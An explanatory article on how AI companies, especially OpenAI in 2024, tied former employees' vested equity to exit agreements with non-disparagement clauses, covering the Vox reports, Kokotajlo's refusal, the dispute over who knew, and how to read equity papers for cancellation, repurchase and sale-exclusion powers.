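# Equity clawback and forfeiture as a means of silencing former employees of AI companies

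## Equity pay, exit agreements and why they can silence people

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies pay much of their staff's compensation in equity, either an ownership stake in the company or a contractual claim on its profits or value. A company that can cancel or take back equity after employees leave can use that threat to stop them from criticising it. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had been telling departing employees that they could lose equity they had already earned unless they signed an agreement never to criticise the company. Within days OpenAI apologised and told former staff, in a memo described by NBC Los Angeles, that it had not cancelled any such equity and would not do so.

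### Why AI companies pay in equity

A young company can grant equity without spending cash upfront. Technology workers often accept a lower starting salary in return for a stake that may be worth far more years later, and equity often makes up most of their pay, according to Business Insider's *Despite recent apologies and reassurances, documents leaked to Vox show OpenAI pressured* (2024). Companies usually give investors further reasons for paying in equity. *Executive compensation*, a page by the law firm Cooley, uses typical wording: equity links pay to long-term performance, creates "an ownership culture", aligns staff with stockholders and helps retain them.

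Leading AI companies pay unusually large sums in equity. OpenAI's stock-based compensation averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, across roughly 4,000 employees, according to *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* (Fore, 2026). Google's average before its stock market listing in the early 2000s was about a sixth as much, after adjusting for inflation. Salaries for many OpenAI roles start at a little over $200,000, so an average year's equity was worth around seven times a starting salary. The typical employee may have received less, because a few very large grants can raise the average. Fore attributes the size of the awards to retention, since rival laboratories were trying to hire the same people.

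The equity takes several forms. A stock option is a right to buy shares later at a price fixed when the option is granted, and a restricted stock unit is a promise of shares once the employee meets certain conditions. Before its restructuring in 2025, OpenAI gave its staff profit participation units (PPUs), which were claims on the company's future profits rather than ordinary shares.

### Vesting, forfeiture and clawback

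Employees earn an equity grant over time by staying at the company, a process called vesting. Suppose an engineer joins an AI company with a grant of 4,800 units, each worth $250 at the time, or $1.2 million in all. The grant vests over four years with a one-year "cliff", meaning that nothing vests during the first 12 months and then a quarter of the units vest at once. After that, 100 units vest every month.

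| Engineer leaves after | Vested units (kept) | Unvested units (lost) | Vested units at $250 | Vested units at $500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 months | 0 | 4,800 | $0 | $0 |
| 12 months | 1,200 | 3,600 | $300,000 | $600,000 |
| 30 months | 3,000 | 1,800 | $750,000 | $1,500,000 |
| 48 months | 4,800 | 0 | $1,200,000 | $2,400,000 |

If the price has doubled by the time she resigns after 30 months, she gives up unvested units worth $900,000 and leaves with vested units worth $1.5 million on paper.

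The 12-month cliff is the industry standard, but competition for staff has led some AI companies to shorten or drop it. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025) reported that OpenAI cut its initial wait to six months in April 2025 and told staff in December that it was abolishing the wait. Elon Musk's company xAI made a similar change in the summer of 2025. OpenAI said its aim was to encourage new employees to take risks. As a side effect, employees now have vested equity to lose much earlier in their employment.

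Forfeiture is the loss of equity because the holder did not meet a condition in the contract or broke one. The 1,800 units that the engineer gives up by resigning are an ordinary forfeiture, which she knew about when she joined. In a clawback, a company takes back pay or equity that the employee has already earned or received, as when an executive has to repay a bonus. The two overlap when a company cancels vested units because their holder refused to sign a document or spoke out. This is likely to appear in the contract as a forfeiture, because the units lapse under a written condition, but journalists tend to call it a clawback, because the employee had already done the work. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), for instance, described staff as at risk of having equity "clawed back".

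### Equity that its holder cannot sell

The engineer can't readily spend her $1.5 million because it is equity in a private company, which decides who may buy its equity and when. Shares in a listed company, by contrast, trade every working day. OpenAI (2025) states that nobody may transfer its equity, directly or indirectly, without its written consent, and that any attempt to do so is void. The restriction covers pledges, so a holder also needs consent to use the equity as security for a loan. Nine months before its stock market listing, Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude models, similarly warned that any sale its board had not approved was void. Most startups also require board approval for transfers of common stock, according to Axios' *Anthropic raises alarm over secondary share sales* (2026), and many reserve the right to buy the shares before an outsider can.

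For most holders, the way to turn equity into cash before a listing is a tender offer, an organised sale at which they may sell some of what they have. OpenAI completed one worth $1.5 billion in 2024 and another worth $6.6 billion in October 2025. In August 2026 the Chinese financial news site 金融界 reported a third in *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026). This time OpenAI itself bought about $7 billion of equity from current and former staff, at a price that valued the company at $852 billion. According to the same report, staff want such sales because the longer a company stays private, the more likely their holdings are to cause them tax and cash-flow problems. OpenAI and Anthropic staff had cashed out US$14 billion, according to *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026).

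Some employees prefer to wait before selling their shares. An Anthropic sale in early 2026 came in below the $5 billion to $6 billion that investors had reportedly been willing to buy, perhaps because staff expected a better price after the listing. Those who waited did well on paper. When Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, its roughly 5,300 employees reportedly held equity worth $232 billion, an average of nearly $44 million each, according to *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026). Even a listing does not let employees sell everything at once. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) noted that the company's filing set later resale dates for some restricted stock.

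Someone who leaves a private AI company may depend on it financially for years, because her wealth is in equity that she can sell only with the company's permission, and often only at an event the company organises. A former employee of a listed company can sell her vested shares once any resale restrictions end, and put the proceeds out of the company's easy reach before she says anything.

### What a departing employee signs

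An exit agreement is a contract that a company asks a departing employee to sign. It commonly includes several promises that people tend to confuse.

A general release is a promise to give up legal claims against the other party, such as claims for unpaid wages or discrimination. A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) is a promise not to reveal specified confidential information. Many employees sign an NDA when they join, and the exit agreement repeats or extends it. A non-disparagement clause is a promise not to criticise the company, and it can cover true criticism based entirely on public information.

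A month after leaving, the engineer might write on social media: "I have read the company's published safety policy, and I think it is too weak to rely on." The remark would break a non-disparagement clause, although anyone else could lawfully write the same sentence. It would not break an ordinary NDA, because it reveals nothing confidential, or the general release, because it makes no legal claim. If she added an unpublished test result to support her view, she would break the NDA as well. Suing the company over her pay, for example, would break the release.

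News reports often call the whole exit agreement "an NDA", which makes a ban on criticism look like a way to protect secrets. NDAs are standard at many technology companies, but according to Bloomberg, some OpenAI employees objected to the link between non-disparagement and their shares.

### New money, earned equity and executive pay

A contract normally needs consideration, meaning something of value that each side gives in return for the other's promise. In the usual exit agreement, the company's consideration is severance, which the employee had no prior right to. Suppose the company offers the engineer $75,000 to sign a release and a non-disparagement clause. If she refuses, she doesn't get the $75,000, but she keeps her vested units. The offer can still put pressure on her if she has just lost her job and has rent to pay, but she is no worse off than if the company had offered nothing.

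Now suppose that the company offers no severance and tells her that it will cancel her vested units unless she signs. Refusing costs her $1.5 million, twenty times as much as in the first case, and leaves her much worse off than if she had never received the document. The company gets her silence without paying anything new for it. It may reply that its equity papers always contained this condition, so she never owned the units outright. Whether that reply succeeds depends on the papers and local law. The condition would still surprise most employees, who take "vested" to mean that the equity is theirs. The Vox report of May 2024, as excerpted in AllSides' *Leaked OpenAI documents reveal aggressive tactics toward former employees* (2024), called the provision "fairly uncommon in Silicon Valley".

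Clawbacks are a fairly common and accepted practice, and US law requires some of them for senior executives. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, if misconduct leads a public company to restate its accounts, its chief executive and chief financial officer must repay certain bonuses and profits on share sales. A 2022 rule from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, requires listed companies to recover incentive pay from executive officers if it was based on incorrect figures, even if nobody was at fault. The company recovers only the amount above what the corrected figures would have justified. The rule does not cover equity that vests only with time served, like the engineer's. Many companies also have their own policies that let them recover pay after serious misconduct.

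These clawbacks recover a payment that the executive should not have received, or penalise wrongdoing in the job. A threat against a former employee's vested equity has neither basis. No one disputes that the engineer worked her 30 months or that the company counted her units correctly. She would lose the equity for refusing to sign, or for later criticism that may be accurate, and the amount at risk is unrelated to any harm the criticism might do.

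### The companies' case for exit agreements

Companies have serious reasons for wanting departing staff to sign exit agreements, most obviously to protect trade secrets. People who build advanced models know about training methods, unreleased products and security weaknesses that a competitor or a hostile government would pay to learn about. Critics of the companies largely accept this. In the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), 13 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for a culture of open criticism "so long as trade secrets and other intellectual property interests are appropriately protected".

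Companies also want a release because it lets both sides treat the employment as over, and the company doesn't have to keep lawyers and records ready for a claim that may arrive years later. Employees benefit too when the release comes with severance.

The last reason companies use non-disparagement clauses is to protect themselves from unfair attack. A former employee speaks with an insider's authority even if she saw only part of a decision, and the company may be unable to answer her without disclosing confidential work or details of her employment record. Defamation law provides a remedy for false statements of fact, but only after a slow and costly lawsuit, and it does not cover harsh opinions. Some non-disparagement clauses are mutual, meaning the company also promises not to disparage the former employee. When OpenAI released its former staff from their non-disparagement obligations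 in 2024, it made an exception for mutual agreements.

Each of these reasons supports a different part of the package. Secrecy justifies an NDA, but an engineer who signed one when she joined must keep the company's secrets whether or not she signs anything when she leaves. Finality justifies a release of legal claims. Only the fear of unfair attack supports a non-disparagement clause, and a clause that also forbids accurate criticism is much broader than that fear justifies. None of the three reasons explains why a company should pay for these promises with equity the employee has already earned when it could offer severance.

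### The public's interest in hearing from insiders

Outsiders can see little of what goes on inside an AI developer, which weighs against the companies' reasons. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, cites an index that scored 14 major developers on how much they disclosed in 2024. On average, they scored 47% for disclosing information about risks and 31% for disclosing what they did to reduce them. It was also unclear whether leading developers followed several recommended practices for securing model weights, the files that contain a trained model.

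Security weaknesses are a good example of what only an insider can report. William Saunders, who worked at OpenAI for three years, told a US Senate subcommittee in September 2024 that there were long periods when he or hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed the access controls and stolen the company's most advanced systems, including GPT-4 (Saunders, 2024, *Written Testimony of William Saunders*). This is one witness's account, but no customer or academic could have found such a weakness by using the product, and the company had an obvious motive to keep it quiet. Saunders asked for a clear point of contact for insiders and legal protection for those who use it.

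Existing protection for whistleblowers, people who report wrongdoing in their own organisation, centres on breaches of the law, so it often leaves out conduct that may be dangerous but is legal. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of a company that releases a model without following its own safety policy. They suggest that legislators consider also protecting good-faith reports of risk. They call the question of how such protection should interact with NDAs essential, but leave it open.

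In an open letter of June 2024, Hilton and colleagues asked AI companies not to forbid criticism about risks, and not to retaliate against it "by hindering any vested economic benefit". They accepted that once a company has an adequate anonymous channel to its board, to regulators and to an independent expert body, staff should raise concerns there first. Six of the 13 signatories were anonymous, including four who then worked at OpenAI.

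The letter also shows how hard it is to judge how much insiders have to disclose. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found the public allegations that accompanied it thin. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the organisers, made one specific complaint, that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied it. Platformer suggested that the signatories' agreements with their employers might have prevented them from saying more. They may also have had little more to report, and outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right.

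## How OpenAI used vested equity to obtain signatures

Until 17 May 2024, few people outside OpenAI knew that the company asked departing staff to promise not to criticize it. That week, its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, had resigned along with Jan Leike. The two led the "superalignment" team, which worked on how to control AI systems more capable than people. Leike's first public explanation was only "I resigned", and observers began to wonder why nobody who had left would talk. In *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*, Kelsey Piper (2024) reported for Vox that one reason was the exit agreement, which she had seen. It banned criticism of the company for life, and employees could lose all their vested equity if they refused to sign or later broke the ban.

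Five days later, Vox published a second report by Piper, which drew on hundreds of pages of leaked documents, and released some of them. OpenAI was then worth about $80 billion. The documents show the procedure from the grant of equity to the employee's last weeks at the company.

### The condition in the grant papers

Each grant of PPUs came with a unit grant agreement. According to the exit letter that OpenAI (2024) later sent to people who resigned, Section 4 required anyone who left to sign a release of claims within 60 days or lose their vested units. Piper wrote on social media that no one she had spoken to at OpenAI had given this requirement much thought. Even an employee who read the papers closely could have expected to sign only an ordinary waiver of legal claims.

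The same condition appeared in OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), which governed the holding company for staff equity. Under section 7.5(c), if a departing holder did not deliver a general release "in form and substance acceptable to the Company" within 60 days, her units would be "cancelled and reduced to zero" from the day she left.

Section 7.5(c) covers claims against the company and its members, not criticism. But OpenAI had reserved the right to approve the wording of the release, so it could give departing employees a much longer document and present it as the release they had agreed to sign years before. Few of them could have known whether a court would accept that reading.

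### The exit letter and the "General Release"

When someone resigned, OpenAI sent a letter of less than two pages to confirm the date. Much of it covered routine matters such as expense reports, key cards, laptops and health insurance. In one sentence, OpenAI told anyone with vested units that "you are required to sign a release of claims agreement within 60 days" to keep them. The letter did not mention non-disparagement.

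The agreement, titled "General Release", ran to 25 numbered paragraphs. The release covered claims over pay, discrimination, retaliation and much else. The agreement also contained a non-disparagement clause, a confidentiality clause covering its own terms, a promise not to interfere with OpenAI's relationships with staff, suppliers and investors, and an arbitration clause that kept most disputes out of court.

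The non-disparagement clause had no end date. It applied to disparaging or derogatory statements made "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation", with an exception for rights that an employee cannot legally waive. The clause was somewhat narrower than a ban on all criticism, but a researcher who wanted to warn the public about OpenAI's safety practices could hardly have relied on the warning being allowed.

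In return, according to paragraph 1 of the agreement, the employee "will retain all equity Units, if any, vested as of the Termination Date". OpenAI offered no severance or extra units. In Piper's view, the company had crossed a line that many people in the technology industry regard as nearly sacred.

### Seven days to decide

The grant papers gave departing employees 60 days to sign a release, but in practice they had a week. Under paragraph 24, the release became void unless the employee signed it within seven days, and Vox reviewed two cases in which the exit papers expired on that schedule. An employee who missed that deadline formally had more than seven weeks left to meet the condition in her grant agreement, but she needed a release that OpenAI would accept, and the one it had offered her had lapsed.

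OpenAI resisted when former employees asked for more time. When one asked for another week to review the documents, a company representative answered that the agreement "requires your signature within 7 days". When another asked for two more weeks, the company replied that "if you don't sign, it could impact your equity", that the same was true for everyone, and that OpenAI was "just doing things by the book".

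OpenAI set a deadline for signing even though it was offering no money. Severance offers ordinarily have deadlines because a company does not want to leave an offer of money open indefinitely. The employee had a week to find a lawyer who understood PPUs, which few lawyers outside OpenAI had any reason to know about. The exit letter alone refers to two company agreements and the employee's own grant agreements, and the lawyer would have needed all of them to work out what she could lose by refusing. By signing, she also confirmed that she had acted "without any duress or undue influence" and had either used a lawyer or chosen not to.

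Piper consulted four experts in employment and labour law. One of them, the California lawyer Chambord Benton-Hayes, called a threat to claw back vested equity "egregious and unusual". Most of the former employees gave in and signed.

### The switch from cancellation to exclusion

After one man declined to sign the first version and hired a lawyer, OpenAI sent him different papers. The company had earlier threatened that he could lose his units. It now warned that unless he signed, he would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events" or any other sale it sponsored while it remained private.

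If the company had carried out this warning, he would have kept his units but been unable to sell them for as long as OpenAI stayed private and excluded him from tender offers. The Aestas agreement let the holding company's manager, another OpenAI entity, choose who could take part in a tender offer. Vox pointed out that OpenAI could exclude people this way and still truthfully say it had never clawed back anyone's vested equity.

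When Vox asked whether OpenAI had used this tactic or planned to, a spokesperson replied that former employees had historically been able to sell "at the same price regardless of where they work", and that the company did not expect this to change. The reply did not cover what would have happened to someone who refused to sign. Vox could not establish who had authorised the warning, and former employees told Piper they worried that OpenAI could give up one method of retaliation and still have others in its documents.

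### How secrecy hid the practice

Anyone who signed had to keep the terms of the release confidential "now and forever". They could tell their lawyer, tax adviser, accountant and immediate family, but they were liable if any of those people told someone else. Piper reported that even acknowledging the agreement's existence was a breach. The version that Vox published bars disclosure of "the terms and monetary settlement amount" but does not expressly mention the agreement's existence. That omission can't have helped former employees much, because they would most naturally acknowledge the agreement by explaining that they had promised not to criticise OpenAI, and that promise was one of the terms.

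The confidentiality clause helps explain how the practice stayed out of public view from 2019, when OpenAI's management later said it began, until 2024. People who had signed could not warn colleagues still at the company, who would face the same papers when they left. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post written soon after Piper's first report, put the number of former employees under the ban in the hundreds and argued that many current staff had not realised what was happening.

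Outsiders could only guess who had signed unless former employees told them. William Saunders, who later testified to the Senate about OpenAI's security, resigned in February 2024 and answered "no comment" when asked why. Outsiders could not tell from this whether he had signed, because many people choose to keep quiet about a former employer. Cullen O'Keefe, who left for a research institute on law and AI, stated publicly that he had no non-disparagement obligation to OpenAI.

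Secrecy also weakened the position of each person deciding whether to sign. If OpenAI never cancelled anyone's units, as it later stated, then anyone who refused to sign kept them. This was the most useful thing a departing employee could have known during the seven days she had to decide, but she had almost no way to find out.

### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher and resigned in April 2024. He had hoped the company would act more responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI describes as AI systems "generally smarter than humans", but had lost confidence that it would. He refused to sign the exit agreement.

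He explained in an online discussion that he refused because he wanted to remain free to criticise OpenAI in future, although he did not yet know what he would want to say and was a little scared of media attention. He still had to honour the confidentiality agreement from when he was hired, but by refusing he avoided taking on new obligations when he left.

Kokotajlo believed at the time that he had given up his equity, which TIME later valued at about $2 million. He found it hard to value himself, but estimated that it would have made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. Together with TIME's figure, that implies about $350,000 of other wealth. He told readers that his family was doing fine and that he did not know whether the sacrifice had been worth it.

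Kokotajlo made his decision assuming that he would lose his vested units. After OpenAI promised in May not to cancel vested equity, he confirmed that he still had them. If his employment ended in mid-April, his 60 days ran until mid-June, so OpenAI could truthfully say on 17 May that it had never cancelled any vested equity, even though he had good reason to expect that it would cancel his.

Kokotajlo had kept his freedom to criticize OpenAI, and in June 2024 he accused the company of "recklessly racing" to be the first to build AGI. He made the remarks to the New York Times, and Platformer reproduced them.

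### The dispute over who knew

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised on X on 18 May, the day after Piper's first report. He acknowledged that the exit papers had contained "a provision about potential equity cancellation", said it should never have been in any document, and called the episode one of the few times he had been genuinely embarrassed running the company. He also wrote that a team had been fixing the paperwork for about a month. Getahun's *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements* highlights his claims that OpenAI had never used the provision and that he had not known about it.

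In a message to staff leaked to Vox, Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, acknowledged that the provision had been in place since 2019. He wrote that the team had caught it about a month earlier, and he took the blame for its having lasted so long.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2019 | The provision is in place, by Kwon's account |
| 10 April 2023 | Date of the Aestas agreement, with the 60-day cancellation clause and Altman's signatures |
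| 2024 | Kwon and Diane Yoon, the vice president of people, sign an exit letter that makes vested units conditional on a release |
| Spring 2024 | An OpenAI representative refuses an employee's request for another week |
| April 2024 | Kokotajlo resigns without signing; OpenAI's team notices the provision, by Kwon's account |
| 17 May 2024 | Vox publishes its first report; OpenAI states that it has never cancelled vested equity |
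| 18 May 2024 | Altman apologises and says he did not know |
| 22 May 2024 | Vox publishes its second report, on the leaked papers; OpenAI announces changes to its exit process |

The signatures are the main evidence against these accounts. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, is the company's named signatory on the release. Altman's name is on all three signature blocks of the Aestas agreement. He signed one for the OpenAI entity that managed the holding company, and the other two for the holding company's members, for whom the same entity held a power of attorney. Gizmodo took the papers to suggest that Altman did know.

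Altman's signature is limited evidence that he knew about the 60-day clause. The clause is on page 51 of a dense legal agreement that restated an earlier one, and chief executives often sign such documents on their lawyers' advice without reading every page. His statement "i did not know this was happening" could refer to the clause or to what staff were telling people as they left. If he meant the conduct of staff, his signature does not contradict him. Still, he had the chance to learn of the clause when he signed, a year before the story broke. He also had a particular reason to look for it, because he was signing on behalf of the people whose units it put at risk.

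Kwon's position is harder to defend on these grounds. He signed the exit letter as OpenAI's general counsel, and the letter is short and states the condition in plain English. He might have known about the release without noticing that the document sent under that name also restricted criticism. But if he read the letter, he must have seen that vested equity was at stake, because the sentence stating the condition begins "If you have any vested Units". Perhaps he signed many routine letters without reading them, which would fit his admission of fault.

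Vox asked OpenAI how the clauses could have got into the Aestas agreement without Altman's knowledge, but the company did not answer directly. Kwon instead apologised for distressing people who had worked hard for OpenAI, and said the company was trying to put things right as quickly as possible.

The question of what Altman knew came up again in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, brought against the company and Altman in 2024, accusing them of betraying its founding agreement by putting profit first. In April 2025 twelve former employees asked the court to hear them in the case. One of them, Todor Markov, called Altman "a person of low integrity" in a declaration and accused him of lying directly to employees about how much he knew about the exit agreements and how involved he was in them. This is one former employee's judgement, and it would take documents or other witnesses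 to confirm it. On 18 May 2026 the jury found for OpenAI and Altman because Musk had brought his claims too late, so it made no finding on what Altman had known about the agreements.

### What the papers can show about intent

OpenAI maintained throughout that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity. In its statement of 22 May, it added that this was true "even when people didn't sign the departure documents", which implies that some people had refused to sign and kept their units. The claim may well be true. Vox described nobody who had lost vested units, apart from Kokotajlo, who for a time believed he had given his up. But the claim would also be true if the threat had worked, since a company has no reason to cancel the units of people who sign.

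Some evidence suggests that OpenAI changed its position under pressure. Sources close to the company told Piper that they understood its promise not to cancel equity to be a change of policy. When she asked the spokesperson about this, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality." Piper noted that she and a colleague had contacted OpenAI while reporting the story, and that the company could have told the people it had pressed to sign that there had been a misunderstanding.

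The papers leave little doubt that people at some level of OpenAI deliberately tied equity to signatures. The condition appeared in the exit letter and the release as well as in a long agreement, and staff repeated it by email to people who hesitated, so it is unlikely to have been a stray clause that went unnoticed. OpenAI switched to threatening exclusion from sales once a lawyer was involved, which also suggests intent, because someone had to choose the new threat. If the new papers were part of the repairs that Altman and Kwon described, OpenAI had removed the threat of cancellation but kept the pressure to sign.

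The papers are much weaker evidence of why OpenAI wanted silence. OpenAI had ordinary reasons to want a release, and the non-disparagement clause may have come from a standard form. Parts of the release read as though OpenAI had adapted them from an investment firm's paperwork. The release protects the secrets of any "portfolio company, founder, partnership, fund", and two of its 25 paragraphs are blank placeholders. OpenAI had its own startup fund by then, so the wording may have been intentional. A lawyer may also have reused a template that nobody reconsidered as the units became valuable.

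A source close to the company told Vox that the incorporation documents "set up multiple ways to retaliate against departing employees" who criticised it. That fairly describes what OpenAI could have done with them, but nothing in the letter, the release or the Aestas agreement shows that anyone wrote them to hide safety problems in particular. Drafts and internal messages from 2019, and the instructions given to staff who answered requests for more time, would be better evidence of purpose than the finished documents.

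## Reading equity papers for power over former staff

OpenAI threatened to cancel the units of people who would not sign, and its papers also gave it the right to cancel the units of staff it dismissed, buy units back when it chose, and decide who could sell. An employee who looks only for a non-disparagement clause will miss these powers, because companies usually put them among provisions on vesting, tax and share sales that she accepts years before she thinks of leaving.

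### Which documents to read, and in what order

The simplest order to read the papers in is the order in which the employee meets them.

| Document | When she sees it | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Offer letter | Before joining | The number and type of units, and any sentence that makes them "subject to" other documents |
| Grant agreement | With each grant | The vesting schedule, what happens when she leaves, and any duty to sign a release |
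| Equity plan | With the grant, or on request | The definition of "cause", repurchase rights, clawback terms and the board's power to amend |
| Holding entity's operating agreement | Often only on request | Cancellation, redemption and transfer, and who decides on each |
| Tender-offer rules | When a sale opens | Who may sell, how much, and what sellers must promise |
| Exit agreement | On leaving | New promises, and what the company gives in return for them |

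A company that grants ordinary shares may have no holding entity, so its charter and bylaws take the place of the operating agreement. Some terms appear only on the website where staff manage their equity. SpaceX could bar people from its share sales for dishonesty, and a former employee told TechCrunch in 2024 that staff often did not know this when they signed up on the site.

Each document can bring in conditions from the next. If an offer letter promises 4,800 units "subject to the plan and the grant agreement", the employee who signs it accepts the terms of both, whether or not she has read them. OpenAI's ban on criticism reached staff through such a chain, from the grant agreement to the Aestas agreement to the release. An employee could therefore have read every paper she received with her grant without finding any mention of criticism.

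A condition on equity may depend on a document that doesn't exist yet when the employee signs, or that changes later. To take part in OpenAI's share sales, departing staff had to comply with "all applicable company policies, as determined by OpenAI", according to CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company’s control over their millions of dollars* (2024). A company can rewrite its policies without asking former staff, and under this wording OpenAI also decided whether they had complied. The phrases "as amended from time to time" and "in form acceptable to the Company" have a similar effect.

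If two documents conflict, a precedence clause usually settles which one applies. A recruiter's email that calls vested units "yours to keep" offers little protection if the grant agreement gives priority to an operating agreement that allows cancellation. An "entire agreement" clause may exclude the email altogether.

The employee also needs the right version of each document, because old plans can govern equity long after a company stops using them for new grants. SpaceX's *Amended & Restated 2015 Equity Incentive Plan* was set to terminate in March 2025. When the company listed its shares in June 2026, people still held options on about 83 million shares under that plan, according to SpaceX's *Form S-8 Registration Statement* (2026). Someone with grants from 2019 and 2025 may therefore need to read two sets of conditions. Many plans prevent the board from reducing rights under an existing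 grant without the holder's written consent, but the exceptions are equally important.

### Seven powers and the words that reveal them

The headings in these papers are a poor guide to what the clauses do. It is more useful to ask what triggers a power, who decides whether it has been triggered, and what the holder loses.

| Power | Trigger | Effect | Wording to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forfeiture for not signing | A deadline passes without a signed release | Vested units lapse | "in order to retain such Units" |
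| Cancellation for breach | The company concludes that a former employee broke a promise | Vested units lapse, perhaps years later | "subject to continued compliance" |
| Reduction to zero after dismissal | The company ends the employment | Vested units become worthless | "terminated by the Company", "for cause" |
| Repurchase | Any departure, or only misconduct | The holder receives cash, at a price the papers define | "redeem", "call right", "Fair Market Value" |
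| Exclusion from tender offers | The company leaves the holder out | She keeps units she cannot sell | "eligible holders", "in good standing" |
| Refusal of consent to transfer | The holder asks to sell, give away or pledge units | She keeps units she cannot use | "any purported transfer is void" |
| Loss of unvested equity | The employment ends | Unvested units lapse | "continuous service" |

### Cancelling what has vested

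A clause that makes vested equity depend on signing a release can be fairly harmless if the company attaches the release form to the grant. The employee can see from the start that she will have to give up legal claims and nothing else. OpenAI's clause was dangerous because it didn't specify what the release would say. The length of the deadline for signing also matters, as does whether the company must supply the form in time for her to meet it.

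The threat of cancellation for breach lasts longer. At OpenAI, signing replaced a threat that would have been resolved within 60 days with one that had no end date. Drafters can create this power without the word "cancel", by writing that the employee "will retain" her units "provided that" she keeps her promises. It also matters who decides that she has broken one. If the papers don't require a finding by a court or arbitrator, the company can cancel first and leave her to sue. A clause that requires written notice and gives her time to correct the problem is much less of a threat, although she can hardly correct a published criticism except by withdrawing it.

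Dismissal gave OpenAI a third route. According to Vox, clauses in the Aestas papers let the company reduce the vested holdings of anyone it dismissed to zero, "at the sole and absolute discretion of the company", without having to show misconduct. This power also affected current staff. A researcher who objected to a product launch in an internal meeting would have had to consider that, if dismissed, she could lose her vested equity as well as her salary.

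Other companies limit the power to dismissal "for cause", so the protection depends on how cause is defined. Theft and fraud are narrow grounds, but "violation of company policy" or "conduct harmful to the company's reputation" could cover a good deal of criticism. Some definitions also let the company decide after a resignation that it could have dismissed the person for cause, so resigning first does not always avoid the clause.

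### Buying units back

A repurchase right looks milder than cancellation because the holder receives money. In June 2024 CNBC reported that a clause in the Aestas papers let OpenAI redeem a former employee's interest, or make her sell it, "at any time and in its sole and absolute discretion". The price was "cash equal to the Fair Market Value of such interest".

Former staff had a particular reason to worry about that price. They told CNBC that with every grant they had to send the US tax authority a form giving the fair market value of the units as $0, and they asked the company whether they could lose their units for nothing. The form does not settle this, because a claim on future profits can be worth nothing on the day of the grant and a great deal five years later, and a redemption clause would normally use the value on the day of redemption. The answer depends largely on how the papers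 define "Fair Market Value". Using the latest tender offer price or an independent appraisal limits the company's discretion, whereas using a figure chosen by its own manager does not. OpenAI replied that it had never required a repurchase at $0. That did not rule out a forced sale at some other price, which one former employee had asked about in late May without receiving an answer.

A buyback at a fair price can still cost the holder a lot if the company chooses the date. Suppose it buys back the engineer's 3,000 vested units at $250, and six months later outside investors pay $500. She has received $750,000 and missed another $750,000, and she could not have waited for the higher price because the company chose when to buy. OpenAI withdrew the provision later that month, as CNBC (2024) reported.

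SpaceX had a similar right with a time limit. According to documents TechCrunch obtained, it could buy back vested shares within six months of an employee's departure, whatever the reason for leaving. If it had dismissed her for cause, it could pay $0 a share. The time limit helps a former employee who wants to speak, because she can wait six months and know that SpaceX no longer has this particular power over her. OpenAI's "at any time" wording gave former employees no such date to wait for.

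Lawyers differed over how unusual these terms are. Mary Russell, a stock options specialist, told TechCrunch that traditional venture-backed startups do not usually reserve a right to buy back vested shares unless the holder has behaved badly. Doug Brayley of the law firm Ropes & Gray told CNBC that OpenAI seemed to be "playing hardball" but was far from alone, and that private companies generally keep wide discretion over repurchases. The two views are compatible if Brayley had mainly voluntary sales in mind. Companies commonly decide when and on what terms to offer a buyback, but they less often force a sale on someone who has done nothing wrong.

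### Deciding who can sell

A company can let former employees keep their units and still limit when and how they sell them. OpenAI had held three tender offers by June 2024, and an internal document that CNBC obtained described three groups of sellers. Current staff sold first. Former staff typically sold months later, and in at least two rounds they could sell no more than $2 million each, while current staff could sell up to $10 million. Former staff who worked for competitors did not join the tender and instead sold directly to OpenAI or to investors it had approved.

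OpenAI told staff that it would try to hold a sale about once a year. At those limits, a current employee could sell $10 million of equity in one round, while a former employee would need five rounds, or about five years. During that time, she would depend on the company to keep holding sales and inviting her.

The company said it separated the groups because it did not want former staff to delay the sale for current staff, and it wanted to know how much current staff would sell before it committed to terms for people who had left. It said it kept competitors' employees apart because it had to give everyone in the same tender the same information, which in earlier rounds had included detailed financial data and information about unannounced dealings with Microsoft. This last reason strongly supports a separate process, but it does not explain the lower limit for former staff who had not joined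 a competitor.

In a statement to CNBC, OpenAI repeated its assurance about equal prices, this time for "all eligible current and former employees". The promise covers price but not the amount or timing, and it leaves OpenAI free to decide who is "eligible". Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI later loosened its rules for former staff.

SpaceX's rules let it bar current and former staff from a tender offer for "an act of dishonesty against the company" or for breaking its written policies, among other reasons. Russell thought such a condition was unusual in a tender agreement. SpaceX was buying back shares about twice a year, so a banned holder could miss many chances to sell. The holder could also lose money, since staff had paid tax on shares that they might then be unable to sell. One former employee told TechCrunch that a ban "effectively zeros out your shares, at least for a long time".

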